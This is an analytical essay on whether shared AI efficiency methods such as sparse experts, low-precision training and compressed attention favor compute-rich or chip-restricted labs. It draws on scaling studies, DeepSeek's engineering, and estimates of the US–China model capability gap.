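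In test scores, whether the lab with more compute gains more depends on how hard the test is. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analyzed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimate that ten times as much training compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) by 0.79. If the same slope holds on other tests, adopting the method might, for example, raise P's score on a hard test from 10% to about 14% and R's from 20% to about 27%, so R's lead would grow from 10 points to 13. On an easy test, P's score would rise from 90% to about 93% and R's from 95% to about 97%, so the lead would shrink from 5 points to 4.

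A small lead can still be worth a lot of money. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) examines a similar question: who benefits when machine learning needs less data. It notes that a model with 99% accuracy completes 99 tasks on average before its first error, while one with 99.9% accuracy completes 999. Large firms may also earn more from an equal improvement, because a 5% rise in user engagement brings more revenue to a company with more users.

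A single method can give R a monopoly on one product and end its monopoly on another, because some products are worth nothing until the model is good enough. If a product needs a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ effective FLOP, neither lab can build it before the discovery, and only R can afterwards. If a product needs 2 × 10²⁵, only R can build it at first, but P can build it too once P discovers the method.

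### Serving many copies

Training is often the smaller part of a lab's computing. Heim and Huang write in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* that AI companies typically spend 60–80% of their compute running finished models.

Suppose R serves users with 100,000 chips and P with 10,000, and each chip can handle 50 users at once. A method that triples this number raises R's capacity from 5 million users to 15 million and P's from 500,000 to 1.5 million. R still has ten times P's capacity, and again gains ten times as much. Unlike in training, no scaling law shrinks the benefit, because the millionth copy of a model works as well as the first. The oil analogy fits serving users much better than it fits training, since each extra mile driven is also as long as the first.

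Extra capacity is only useful if there is demand for it. If R already serves everyone willing to pay, it can serve them with a third of the chips and use the other 67,000 for training and research. If P has been turning customers away, it can triple its sales. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that limited access to chips makes it hard for Chinese startups to serve their users while training their next models. A saving may therefore be worth more per chip to P, even if its total value is greater for R.

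### The access effect and the performance effect

The most careful version of the argument for large labs is older than DeepSeek-V3. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the path from money to performance in two steps:

- *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*): an investment of *i* dollars buys a budget of *b* operations. The function *f*ₕ is the price performance of the hardware.
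- *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*): the budget produces a model with performance *p*. The function *f*ₐ is the efficiency of the algorithms.

Together these give *p* = *f*꜀(*i*) = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where they call *f*꜀ compute investment efficiency. Sparse experts improve *f*ₐ. Low-precision arithmetic improves *f*ₕ, because it lets a chip complete more operations for the same money.

An improvement in *f*꜀ lowers the cost of a given performance (the access effect) and raises the performance that a given investment buys (the performance effect). In the paper's example of falling cost, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues took the two effects from Tucker and colleagues, who treated a data-efficient algorithm as if it had a constant factor more data. A fixed compute multiplier applies the same idea to compute.

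Under the model, the largest investor will reach each new capability first, and smaller ones will follow as methods improve. In the two-lab example, P needs methods ten times as efficient to match R's original model on P's budget. That takes about 2.2 years if algorithms improve by 2.8x a year, or 1.7 years at 4x. In the meantime, R will have moved ahead by the same factor. A constant tenfold ratio therefore means a constant delay, which only faster shared progress would shorten.

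Heim also co-wrote the RAND commentary that applied the two effects to DeepSeek, so the commentary and the model don't independently support each other. The model is also purely conceptual. Pilz and colleagues say their curves are not meant to show real slopes, and they list several conditions under which leaders would keep or lose their advantage.

Once the leading lab is near the performance ceiling on a task, further efficiency mostly helps everyone else catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a voice control system that has to recognize twenty commands gains nothing from learning rare words.

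Winner-takes-all markets help the leader. An early lead can bring network effects, economies of scale and customers who find it hard to switch, all of which may outlast the technical lead. In trading or litigation, being slightly better than the opponent may be enough to win. Tucker and colleagues add that a shared efficiency gain doesn't change the order of the competitors, so it doesn't affect who wins in a pure winner-takes-all market.

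Rising investment also widens the leader's advantage. The first version of the model holds every budget fixed, but the largest developers have increased theirs much faster than others. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4. If R's budget doubles and P's doesn't, the ratio rises from 10 to 20, but the extra factor of two comes from R's spending, not P's method.

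Amodei predicted that American and Chinese labs would both adopt DeepSeek's innovations in training runs costing billions of dollars. They would spend as much as they had already planned and get better models, which is the performance effect. Whether efficiency makes labs spend even more is a separate argument. His prediction doesn't require the methods to work better for American labs, and he expected any American lead to come from having millions of chips that Chinese labs could not get.

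Labs may not have equal access to improvements. Large developers can hire more researchers and design their own chips, and may keep what they learn to themselves.

### Do diminishing returns erase the lead?

Gundlach and colleagues argue that large budgets will eventually stop giving developers much of an advantage. They compare a leader with a "meek" developer that spends $1,000 on every training run. Both benefit from hardware that improves by 1.4x a year and algorithms that improve by 2.8x, so the meek developer's effective compute grows by 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92x a year. The leader also increases its spending by 3.57x a year, so its effective compute grows by 14x. If both start with *C*₀ = 10²⁰ FLOP, the leader's advantage in loss after *t* years is:

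1070 × (3.92ᵗ × *C*₀)⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵ − 1070 × (14ᵗ × *C*₀)⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵

Both terms shrink toward zero, so the difference between them eventually does too. It peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years and falls to 0.09 by year ten, when the leader is spending 336,000 times as much as the meek developer.

Shared algorithmic progress accounts for much of this result. Without it, the lead would peak at about 0.44 after eight years. By this measure, shared methods help the poorer developer more, the opposite of what commentators claimed in early 2025.

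The argument is even stronger for inference. A user who can run a model for a tenth of the previous cost can afford one ten times as large. Developers usually increase training data along with model size, so a model ten times as large takes about a hundred times as much compute to train. The user soon reaches the largest model available and has then fully caught up. This applies only if somebody offers that model at the cost of running it, as happens with open weights.

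The best reply comes from Fogelson and colleagues, a team that includes all three people who made the original argument. They prove that when budgets diverge exponentially, the lead always vanishes on a measure with an upper limit, such as a test score. On a measure without one, the lead generally vanishes only if performance grows more slowly than log log *C*, which is itself extremely slow. Growth with log *C* is already too fast for the lead to vanish, because the difference between the two developers' values of log *C* increases every year, and task length grows faster still.

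Their example is two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each stretch, so cheap models will eventually be nearly as good as expensive ones for this engineer. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible and will always notice the difference between cheap and expensive models. The same steady improvement in the models produces both experiences.

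Convergence can also take a long time, because every lead that eventually closes grows first. With an older estimate of the scaling exponent (−0.057), Gundlach and colleagues find that the lead peaks after about a decade. They also doubt that their model applies to reinforcement learning and training on an AI system's own output, which can teach the system more than human text contains, or to contests in which an opponent looks for weaknesses.

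Restricted labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are far from meek, since they spend much more than $1,000 and keep raising their budgets. Export controls still fit the framework because they slow the growth of one side's compute. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that controls can preserve a lasting lead on unbounded measures but only delay a rival on bounded ones.

In the data that Mertens and colleagues collected, the best models improved mainly because they were trained with more compute. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro rose by 2.5. Larger training runs contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company-specific methods 0.3, while factors specific to the two models subtracted 1.3. Over the whole sample, shared progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5, while the compute of the top models grew nearly 5,000-fold. These figures exclude reasoning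 models and rely on outsiders' estimates of compute for several closed models, although the result holds without those estimates. They suggest that diminishing returns had not made large compute budgets pointless by early 2025.

### Restricted labs publish and compute-rich labs mostly don't

In the comparison so far, R and P have had access to the same methods. In practice, a compute-rich lab can read DeepSeek's papers without publishing its own discoveries. Pilz and colleagues describe how OpenAI published GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost no such information about GPT-4 in 2023. Discoveries that a lab doesn't publish spread only through leaks, employees who change jobs, and other labs making the same discovery.

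Secrecy has increased since then. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, and the average fell to about 40 from 58 the year before. Training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about. Restricted labs are not especially transparent either. DeepSeek and Alibaba, together with Meta, averaged only 30. But the index also covers topics such as data sources and the effects of a model's use, so a lab can explain its architecture in detail and still score badly.

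Webster says Chinese labs continue to publish their models partly because doing so attracts investors, staff and users and puts pressure on American companies' prices. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, is a recent example. The company said it would release the weights a week after launching the model (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). Webster's remark that American companies keep even their trailing models closed is too broad, since Nvidia, OpenAI and Meta have all released open weights. Restricted labs have also used American research, including Google's on sparse experts and Nvidia's LatentMoE, though more knowledge seems to flow from restricted labs to compute-rich ones than the other way.

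Suppose R has a private 2x method that works independently of P's 3x method. R's effective compute is then 20 times P's before P's discovery, 6.7 times while only P has the new method, and 20 times again after R adopts it from P's paper. The ratio is 20 instead of 10 because R keeps its own method secret, and adopting P's method only restores R's earlier lead.

If R's private method is instead its own version of P's, R starts with 30 times as much effective compute as P. P's discovery permanently cuts that lead to 10 times, because R has nothing to adopt. This is why the condition in Amodei's prediction, that American labs had not already found the methods, matters so much. Commentators who say that American labs already had DeepSeek's methods can't also say that those labs gained much from DeepSeek's discovery.

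There is little direct evidence on how much the private methods improve efficiency. Estimates by Mertens and colleagues imply that OpenAI gets about ten times as much performance from each FLOP as small developers do, and that DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much. That would make OpenAI more than four times as efficient as DeepSeek, but the estimate for OpenAI is so imprecise that OpenAI may have no advantage.

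Compute also affects who finds the next method. RAND argues that American companies can run far more experiments because they have more chips, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment (2025) says DeepSeek could do the same with more. A method that cuts the compute needed per experiment to a third gives R ten times as many extra experiments as P. If R keeps the results secret, the ratio could grow over time even though the original method helped both labs equally. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argues the opposite, that scarcity has pushed Chinese companies to find efficient methods. They would still have those methods if they later obtained better chips. Neither side has measured how many useful discoveries a lab makes per chip.

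R depends on P's willingness to publish. If P kept its next 3x method secret, the ratio would stay at 6.7 until R found an equivalent. Webster writes that the Chinese government could stop its companies from releasing model weights but has so far accepted the risks. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for both openness in AI and security and control. Webster thinks the government has not decided how to balance these goals, and that growing cyber capabilities could lead it to restrict future releases.

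## Do the savings grow with larger runs and better chips?

The two-lab example gave both labs the same multiplier. Suppose instead that a method makes P's training three times as efficient and R's four times, because R trains larger models or owns better chips. Once both labs use it, R's lead in effective compute grows from 10 times to about 13. A shared method widens the ratio between two labs only if its multiplier is larger for the richer one, so it matters whether real methods save more on larger runs or better chips.

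### What earlier algorithms suggest

According to one earlier estimate, better algorithms made language-model pre-training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated the sources of that gain. They replaced the modern components of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements less than doubled the compute needed. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching to transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network, predicted a total of 21.7x, but the measured total was 7.9x.

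The team explains the shortfall by analogy with putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably work worse there than in a Model T, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines have improved. DeepSeek's published multipliers may likewise overstate the gains for a lab that adds small experts or a new number format to a system it has already tuned in other ways.

The team then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9x at a high loss to 29x at a lower one. Extrapolating to a large 2023 training run (1.3 × 10²² FLOP), the team estimated a 352x gain from switching to transformers and another 3.7x from dividing compute better between model size and training data. On a logarithmic scale, these two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the 3,360x total gain the team reconstructed. The gains from changes made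 to transformers since 2017 barely depended on scale.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped large developers more than small ones. But their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters and took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, so the 2023 figure extrapolates by a factor of about 65,000. If the difference between the two scaling exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would range from 485x to 35,860x. The team trained no sparse models. For mixture-of-experts, they took a 2x multiplier from the literature and applied it at every size, and they tested neither FP8 nor MLA. The study gives a reason to expect that some methods save more at larger scale, but it doesn't show whether DeepSeek's do.

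*Rethinking LLM Advancement* gets closer to them. Its authors, at the University of Chicago, call a method compute-dependent if it pays off mainly in large runs, and they put both sparse experts and sparse attention in that class. For sparse experts they relied on published results. One is a 7x speedup for Google's Switch Transformer. The other is the elevenfold difference in chip-hours between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, which includes every other difference between the two models. They tested several other methods themselves, at two sizes:

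| Method | Expected type | Multiplier at 50 million parameters | Multiplier at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| Layer normalization | Compute-independent | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary positional embedding | Compute-independent | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Both of the above plus FlashAttention | Compute-independent | 3.48x | 1.80x |

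The attention methods improved with model size, from harmful to roughly neutral, but the supposedly compute-independent methods lost much of their advantage, and the combined multiplier fell by almost half. Two sizes that differ by a factor of about two are too few to establish a trend. The larger model's results are also hard to reconcile with each other. Both attention methods reached a lower loss than the baseline, which by the study's definition should give a multiplier of at least 1.

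An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how extreme a dependence on scale could be. Let *A* be the quality of the algorithms and *T* the training compute. The usual model is

capability = *A* × *T*

so better algorithms help everyone in proportion. The appendix contrasts it with

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where an algorithm is only useful up to the amount of compute available to exploit it. If P has *T* = 1, R has *T* = 10, and *A* rises from 1 to 3, then P's capability stays at 1 while R's rises from 10 to 30. In that world a restricted lab could publish a method that was useless to itself and very valuable to its rivals.

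Cunningham and colleagues also offer a different reading of the historical data. Labs may have found algorithms that favor large runs because they were planning large runs. Researchers with a fixed supply of compute would have had more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as academic groups do now. DeepSeek only partly fits this description. Its limited chip supply gave it a strong reason to economize, but V3 took about 250 times as much compute as the 2023 run in the extrapolation above, so DeepSeek was working at a far larger scale than any of these experiments.

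### Sparse experts

Sparse experts have the best evidence of a gain that grows with the training run. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and compared sparse models with dense ones that reached the same loss. The multiplier rose with the compute budget for every sparse design they tested. They fitted this formula:

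multiplier = *Â*^(*a* + *d* log *C* + *β* log *G* + *γ* (log *G*)²)

*C* is the training compute. *Â* is the share of experts that run for each token, adjusted so that the benefit of making the model ever sparser levels off. *G* measures how finely the designer has split the experts. *Â* is below 1 and the fitted exponent is negative, so the multiplier is above 1. For a model that runs 3.1% of its experts, with *G* = 12, the published coefficients give:

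| Training compute | Multiplier over a dense model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 4.6x | Within the range of the experiments |
| 10²² FLOP | 7.2x | Near the size of one larger test |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 11.5x | Extrapolation |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 18x | Extrapolation |

Each tenfold increase in compute raises the multiplier by about 26%. If that holds at the frontier, R's lead over P would grow from 10x to 12.6x once both switch from dense to sparse models. Ordinary algorithmic progress, at 2.8x to 4x a year, would take two to three months to produce the same 26% gain.

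In the larger test, a sparse model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense one with 6.1 billion were each trained on a trillion tokens. The sparse model needed about a seventh of the compute, and their final losses were within about 0.01 of each other. The sparse model scored slightly higher on average across benchmarks (45.5 against 44.0) but much lower on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks (35.7 against 48.0). The result supports a multiplier of around seven at one size but doesn't show how fast the multiplier grows.

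Other studies also find that the savings grow with scale. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), about an earlier sparse model in the same Ling series, found an average multiplier of about 3x between 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, rising with the budget. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that the saving grows with model size and with the number of experts. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organization Forethought, cites another study that put the multiplier at 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP. Forethought concludes from such results that Gundlach's flat 2x is too low and hides a gain that depends on scale. Estimates of the multiplier differ widely, with one study finding 4.6x and another 20x at the same budget. Tian and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how researchers defined expert size, tuned training settings and chose the share of experts that run.

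A well-known 2022 study by Clark and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, finding that the advantage of sparse models disappeared beyond a certain size. Clark's team trained every model on the same amount of text. Tian and colleagues argue that this left the sparse models undertrained, because they do best with more text and fewer active parameters than dense ones. This explanation is plausible, and in their own test the sparse model started more slowly and caught up late. However, the savings didn't rise steadily with model size in DeepSeek's comparisons. Dai and colleagues found savings of 5.7x in a very small model, 2.5x at 16 billion parameters and 3.5x in a preliminary model with 145 billion, though the designs differed and the last two comparisons used benchmark scores instead of loss.

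In the formula, compute appears only in the term for running a small share of the experts, a method Google had published by 2017. A compute-rich lab could therefore get the part of the saving that grows with scale before DeepSeek published anything. DeepSeek's addition, splitting the experts more finely, has the same effect at every scale. Raising *G* from 2 to 12 multiplies efficiency by about 1.4, close to the factor of 1.35 between DeepSeek's design and Google's in Dai's experiment.

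Gundlach and colleagues argue more generally that the growth of a multiplier depends on the algorithm used for comparison. A series of ever-larger sparse transformers would appear to gain 63% a year in algorithmic efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with dense transformers, because they assume that sparse transformers are 2x as efficient as dense ones at every scale. For a lab that adopts a method from DeepSeek, the right comparison is with the method it was using just before.

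### When the cluster sets the limit

These studies all count FLOP, but labs pay for chip-hours. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) combined a scaling law for sparse models with a model of how fast real clusters run them. The three work at Amazon and used Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip. Counting only FLOP, they found that sparser was always better within the range they tested. On 512 chips, though, the sparsest design took 1.7 times as long per FLOP as the densest, and the design with the smallest experts took 2.7 times as long per FLOP as the one with the largest. Small experts give each chip many small multiplications, which use its circuits poorly, and tokens have to travel between chips to reach the experts.

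With these overheads included, the best design left between 91.5% and 96.3% of the parameters inactive for each token, with no consistent trend as the team raised the budget twelvefold. DeepSeek-V3, from a chip-restricted lab, leaves 94.5% inactive, and the 816-billion-parameter model from compute-rich Meta leaves 94.9%, so having more chips evidently doesn't let a lab make its models much sparser.

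This finding doesn't contradict the 26%, which applies to models with a fixed share of active experts. But the two scaling laws give different predictions at very large scales. In Amazon's law, sparse models have a higher loss floor, meaning the loss that remains even with unlimited parameters and data, so a dense model would have a lower loss at some enormous scale. In Ant's law, the sparse model's advantage grows indefinitely. Both laws fit their own experiments well. Ant's prediction may be the better guide for now, because the Amazon team reports that its data don't precisely determine the coefficients behind the higher floor, and that floor is far below the loss of any current model. No controlled experiments anywhere near 10²⁶ FLOP support either law.

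The team also trained four of the designs, the largest with 250 billion parameters. It had correctly predicted how they would rank in speed but overestimated the differences. In two of the runs, the design with finer experts was ahead for much of training when the team counted FLOP, but the coarser design was ahead when it counted hardware time.

### Low precision

The speedup from FP8 grows a little with model size because it depends on how much of a training step consists of multiplications that can use FP8. That share rises in wider models, since the number of parameters grows with the square of the width while much of the other work grows in proportion to the width. Raising the share from 80% to 95% would increase the speedup of the whole step from about 1.5x to 1.6x. The speedup can't exceed the 1.7x measured for the multiplications alone.

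The loss of quality could grow too, but DeepSeek's FP8 and BF16 runs matched closely at both sizes it tested. In 4-bit training, the reported increase in loss is smaller in larger models, falling from under 1.2% and 0.81% in Agrusa's two models to under 0.4% in the much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra. Ultra's figure comes from switching to BF16 partway through training, a gentler test than training a second model from the start. The recipes also differ, so the difference may have nothing to do with size.

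*Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) studied this question with more than 465 small training runs and checked its predictions on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. It treats low precision as a reduction in the number of parameters the model can effectively use. When a developer can choose the model's size, data and precision together, the best precision under the resulting law is about seven or eight bits, whatever the budget. The relative gain from 8-bit training is therefore nearly the same at any scale. The study predates the newest 4-bit recipes, which were designed to lose less than its formula suggests.

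### Compressed attention

How much compressed attention saves depends on the length of the text and how many people use the model, and has little to do with the size of the training run. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports that in Noam Shazeer's original experiments, multi-query attention, the oldest of these methods, cut the time to generate text from 46 microseconds per token to 3.8, but cut training time only from 13.2 microseconds per token to 13.0. A study of training efficiency would therefore give the method a multiplier of about 1 and miss nearly all of its value.

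As with sparse experts, the savings from MLA depend on what it is compared with. Full attention's cache grows with the number of heads, so if the size of MLA's stored vector doesn't change, MLA shrinks the cache by a factor of 7 in a model with 16 heads and 57 in one with V3's 128. Compared with grouped-query attention with eight groups, the factor is 3.6 in both models. A larger model therefore increases the factor only for a lab switching from full attention.

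### Engineering around the H800

Some of DeepSeek's work compensated for a specific weakness of its H800 chips. Chips in the same server exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast internal connection. To meet the 2022 export rule, Nvidia cut NVLink's speed from 900 gigabytes per second on the H100 to 400 on the H800. DeepSeek's engineers therefore avoided tensor parallelism in training, a common technique that splits each layer's tables across several chips, which must then exchange results in every layer.

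Sparse experts need a lot of communication even so. V3's experts for each layer were spread over 64 chips in eight servers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that moving tokens to their experts and back took roughly as long as the calculations. If a chip had simply waited for the data, it would have been idle half the time. The engineers dealt with this in several ways:

- **Limiting the destinations.** The eight routed experts for a token could be in eight different servers. The router may use at most four, and each server receives one copy of the token, which NVLink then passes to the right chips. This limits the traffic on the slow network to half of what it could otherwise be.
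- **Overlapping.** A schedule called DualPipe pairs the forward pass of one group of tokens with the backward pass of another. While the chip calculates for one group, the network moves data for the other.
- **Reserving circuits.** Of the 132 processing units on each H800, 20 did nothing but manage communication.

Some of these savings shrink on better chips. If communication takes as long as calculation, perfectly overlapping the two doubles the speed of training. In one of Nvidia's newer racks, NVLink connects each of 72 Blackwell chips at 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, 18 times the speed of the network link for each of DeepSeek's chips. The Blackwell chips also calculate about 2.3 times as fast. If the same experts fit inside one rack, communication would take roughly 13% as long as calculation, so overlapping could make training at most 1.13 times as fast. DeepSeek would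 have liked to avoid reserving the 20 units, and its engineers asked chip makers for dedicated communication hardware to replace them.

The four-server limit is more widely useful, because any lab whose experts are spread over several servers can benefit from it. H100 clusters commonly have the same network speed between servers as DeepSeek's cluster, so they have the same bottleneck.

A compute-rich lab with a weaker implementation than DeepSeek's could also gain a lot from copying its low-level engineering, whatever chips the lab has. The best design that Sarkar and colleagues found for 256 B200s over 20 days would use 12.4% of the chips' BF16 peak, or about 280 trillion operations per second on each chip. V3 averaged about 340 trillion on H800s, which have less than half the BF16 peak. The comparison favors DeepSeek, since V3 used FP8 and processed about thirty times as many tokens per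 batch, which makes it easier to keep every chip busy. Still, the Amazon team used standard open-source software and found that spreading experts beyond one eight-chip server slowed training, whereas DeepSeek spread them over eight servers and wrote its own communication code to make that work.

### Methods that reward a stronger chip

Four-bit training is the clearest example of a method that saves more on better hardware. Blackwell chips have circuits for 4-bit calculation, but Hopper chips, including the H800, H20 and H200, don't, so on them 4-bit numbers save memory but no calculation time. It makes sense for a company using Hopper chips to do what DeepSeek did with V4, storing the experts in 4 bits but multiplying in FP8. Nvidia had Blackwell chips, so it could benefit from training Nemotron in 4 bits.

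Large racks with fast links favor sparse experts, including ones designed under chip restrictions. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek calculated how quickly V3 could generate text if communication were the only limit. Suppose each chip handles 32 tokens at a time, and each token goes to nine experts, traveling out in 8-bit form and back in 16-bit:

(1 + 2) bytes × 32 tokens × 9 experts × 7,000 numbers ≈ 6 million bytes per layer

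A network link at 50 gigabytes per second moves that data in 121 microseconds. The engineers alternate between two such groups of tokens, so that one group's calculations run while the other's data moves. V3's 61 layers then take 2 × 61 × 121 microseconds, or 14.8 milliseconds per token, and each user would get about 67 tokens per second. At the 72-chip rack's 900 gigabytes per second, the same calculation gives 0.82 milliseconds per token, or about 1,200 tokens per second.

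Real systems are much slower than this, because the calculation leaves out the arithmetic, the reading of memory and the delay before each transfer begins. But it shows that V3's design, which sends every token to nine experts, puts a low ceiling on how fast any one user can receive an answer over DeepSeek's own network. That ceiling is 18 times higher on hardware that DeepSeek cannot freely buy. This is consistent with Amazon's finding that spreading the experts helped in training as long as they stayed within the group of chips that shared fast links. Sarkar and colleagues tested only groups of eight, so their results don't show how far a group of 72 would move the best design toward finer or sparser experts.

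MLA also suits powerful chips, since its extra arithmetic makes it far less useful on an H20 than on an H100. A B200 can do about 280 BF16 operations for each byte it reads from memory, nearly the same as an H100, so it should gain about as much from MLA. The export rules that led to the H20 limited processing power but not memory speed, so they happened to make MLA less useful to the restricted lab that had developed it to save memory.

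These differences between chips are larger than the 26% that sparse experts gain from a tenfold increase in training compute. They also depend on policy. If restricted labs could buy Blackwell racks, or if Chinese chip makers built something similar, both groups would get the same benefit from 4-bit arithmetic and fast links. A larger training budget is a more lasting advantage, but on present evidence it adds less to the multipliers.

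### The cost of finding out

A lab has to test a method before using it in a large run, and small tests can mislead. In Agrusa's experiments, the ranking of 4-bit recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens takes about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, so comparing 20 recipes would take 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. That is 1.4% of the compute P has for its next training run and 0.14% of R's.

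Tests at a realistic size take far more compute. For its larger comparison of FP8 and BF16, DeepSeek trained two models with 230 billion parameters each. If about 21 billion parameters were active in each, as in its similar-sized V2, the pair took around 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 7% of the compute used to train V3. Training a BF16 version of V3 would have taken at least as much compute as the original, and DeepSeek didn't do it. A run that size would use a third of P's budget and about 3% of R's.

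Henry Josephson, one of the Chicago researchers, argues that this gives compute-rich labs an advantage in research. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest post for Epoch AI, he writes that the most valuable methods can look unpromising or even harmful in small models, so only labs that can test them at scale will recognize them. Forethought adds that scale makes such methods easier to spot, because a clumsy first implementation will hide a slight improvement over a carefully tuned old design but not a hundredfold one.

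Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI progress, objects that labs can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few organizations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that what leading labs call a small experiment may now use hundreds of H100s, more than most independent researchers can get. That is reasonable, but DeepSeek has thousands of chips and can also run experiments of that size, though fewer of them. Leading labs and Chinese companies also seem to divide their compute similarly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs, and report similar proportions for Chinese companies.

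When DeepSeek trained V3 in FP8 and published the result, every other lab got the results of a 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP test without paying for it. A compute-rich lab can skip the search through failed recipes and only check that the method still works in its own system and at a larger size. That check can still be expensive. DeepSeek itself ran into instability when it scaled up to V4, and a lab that copies the design into a run thirty times as large as V3's may run into problems that DeepSeek never had to solve.

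## Has the gap between the two groups of labs widened?

If compute-rich labs gain more from shared methods than restricted labs do, their lead should grow once both groups use them, other things being equal. But between early 2025 and late 2026, American labs added chips much faster than Chinese ones, which should have increased their lead even if every method had the same multiplier in both groups. A growing lead would therefore be only weak evidence that compute-rich labs gain more from the methods. A steady or shrinking lead would be evidence against this, although restricted labs may have gained in other ways, such as by training on American models' answers. Such a result also would not show that compute-rich labs gained nothing, because they might have lost their lead altogether without the methods.

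The test also lacks a clear starting date, because the methods appeared over several years and OpenAI and Anthropic don't say which ones they use.

### The lead in months and in points

Most estimates of the gap look backward. The evaluator takes the best Chinese model, finds out when the best American model reached the same level, and counts the months in between. This requires a scale that covers models from different years. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gets one from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams, and so does CAISI, the US government's AI testing center. In CAISI's version, each model has a capability θ, each question has a difficulty δ, and the probability of a correct answer is

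1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(δ − θ))

A computer then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results.

Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch's scale, against 142.7 for OpenAI's o1, which was a month older. By December, the best Chinese score was 145.3, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and the best American score was 154.0, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The gap had grown from 3.3 points to 8.7, although each score is uncertain by a few points. The frontier usually advances 14 points a year, so 8.7 points equal about seven and a half months of progress.

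Other evaluators used different methods. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on nine benchmarks it had committed to beforehand, and similarly evaluated a Zhipu model in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The testing company Artificial Analysis combines benchmarks into an index using its own weights, as in its *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 on that index and, using preliminary results, on Epoch's. Two often-quoted figures are plain percentages, one from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, summarized by Caixin Global (2026), and the other from Bloomberg Intelligence, reported in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The most recent figures are in Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), which follows a new version of the Artificial Analysis index.

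| Date | Source | Chinese model | Distance behind the best American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Artificial Analysis | DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | Under 3 months |
| March 2026 | Stanford, via Caixin Global | Best Chinese model | 2.7% |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | About 8 months |
| June 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01, Epoch's index | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
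| July 2026 | scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| September 2026 | Bloomberg, via China Daily | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | About 3% |
| Late October 2026 | Huxiu, new Artificial Analysis index | Best Chinese model | 12 points |
| December 2026 | Huxiu, new Artificial Analysis index | MiniMax-M4 | 18 points |

The percentages are the least useful of these because their meaning depends on the scale. For example, on a rating scale where the best models score about 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, which means the leader would win about 56% of head-to-head comparisons under the usual Elo formula. On a test where most models get nearly perfect scores, 2.7% could be the whole remaining difference.

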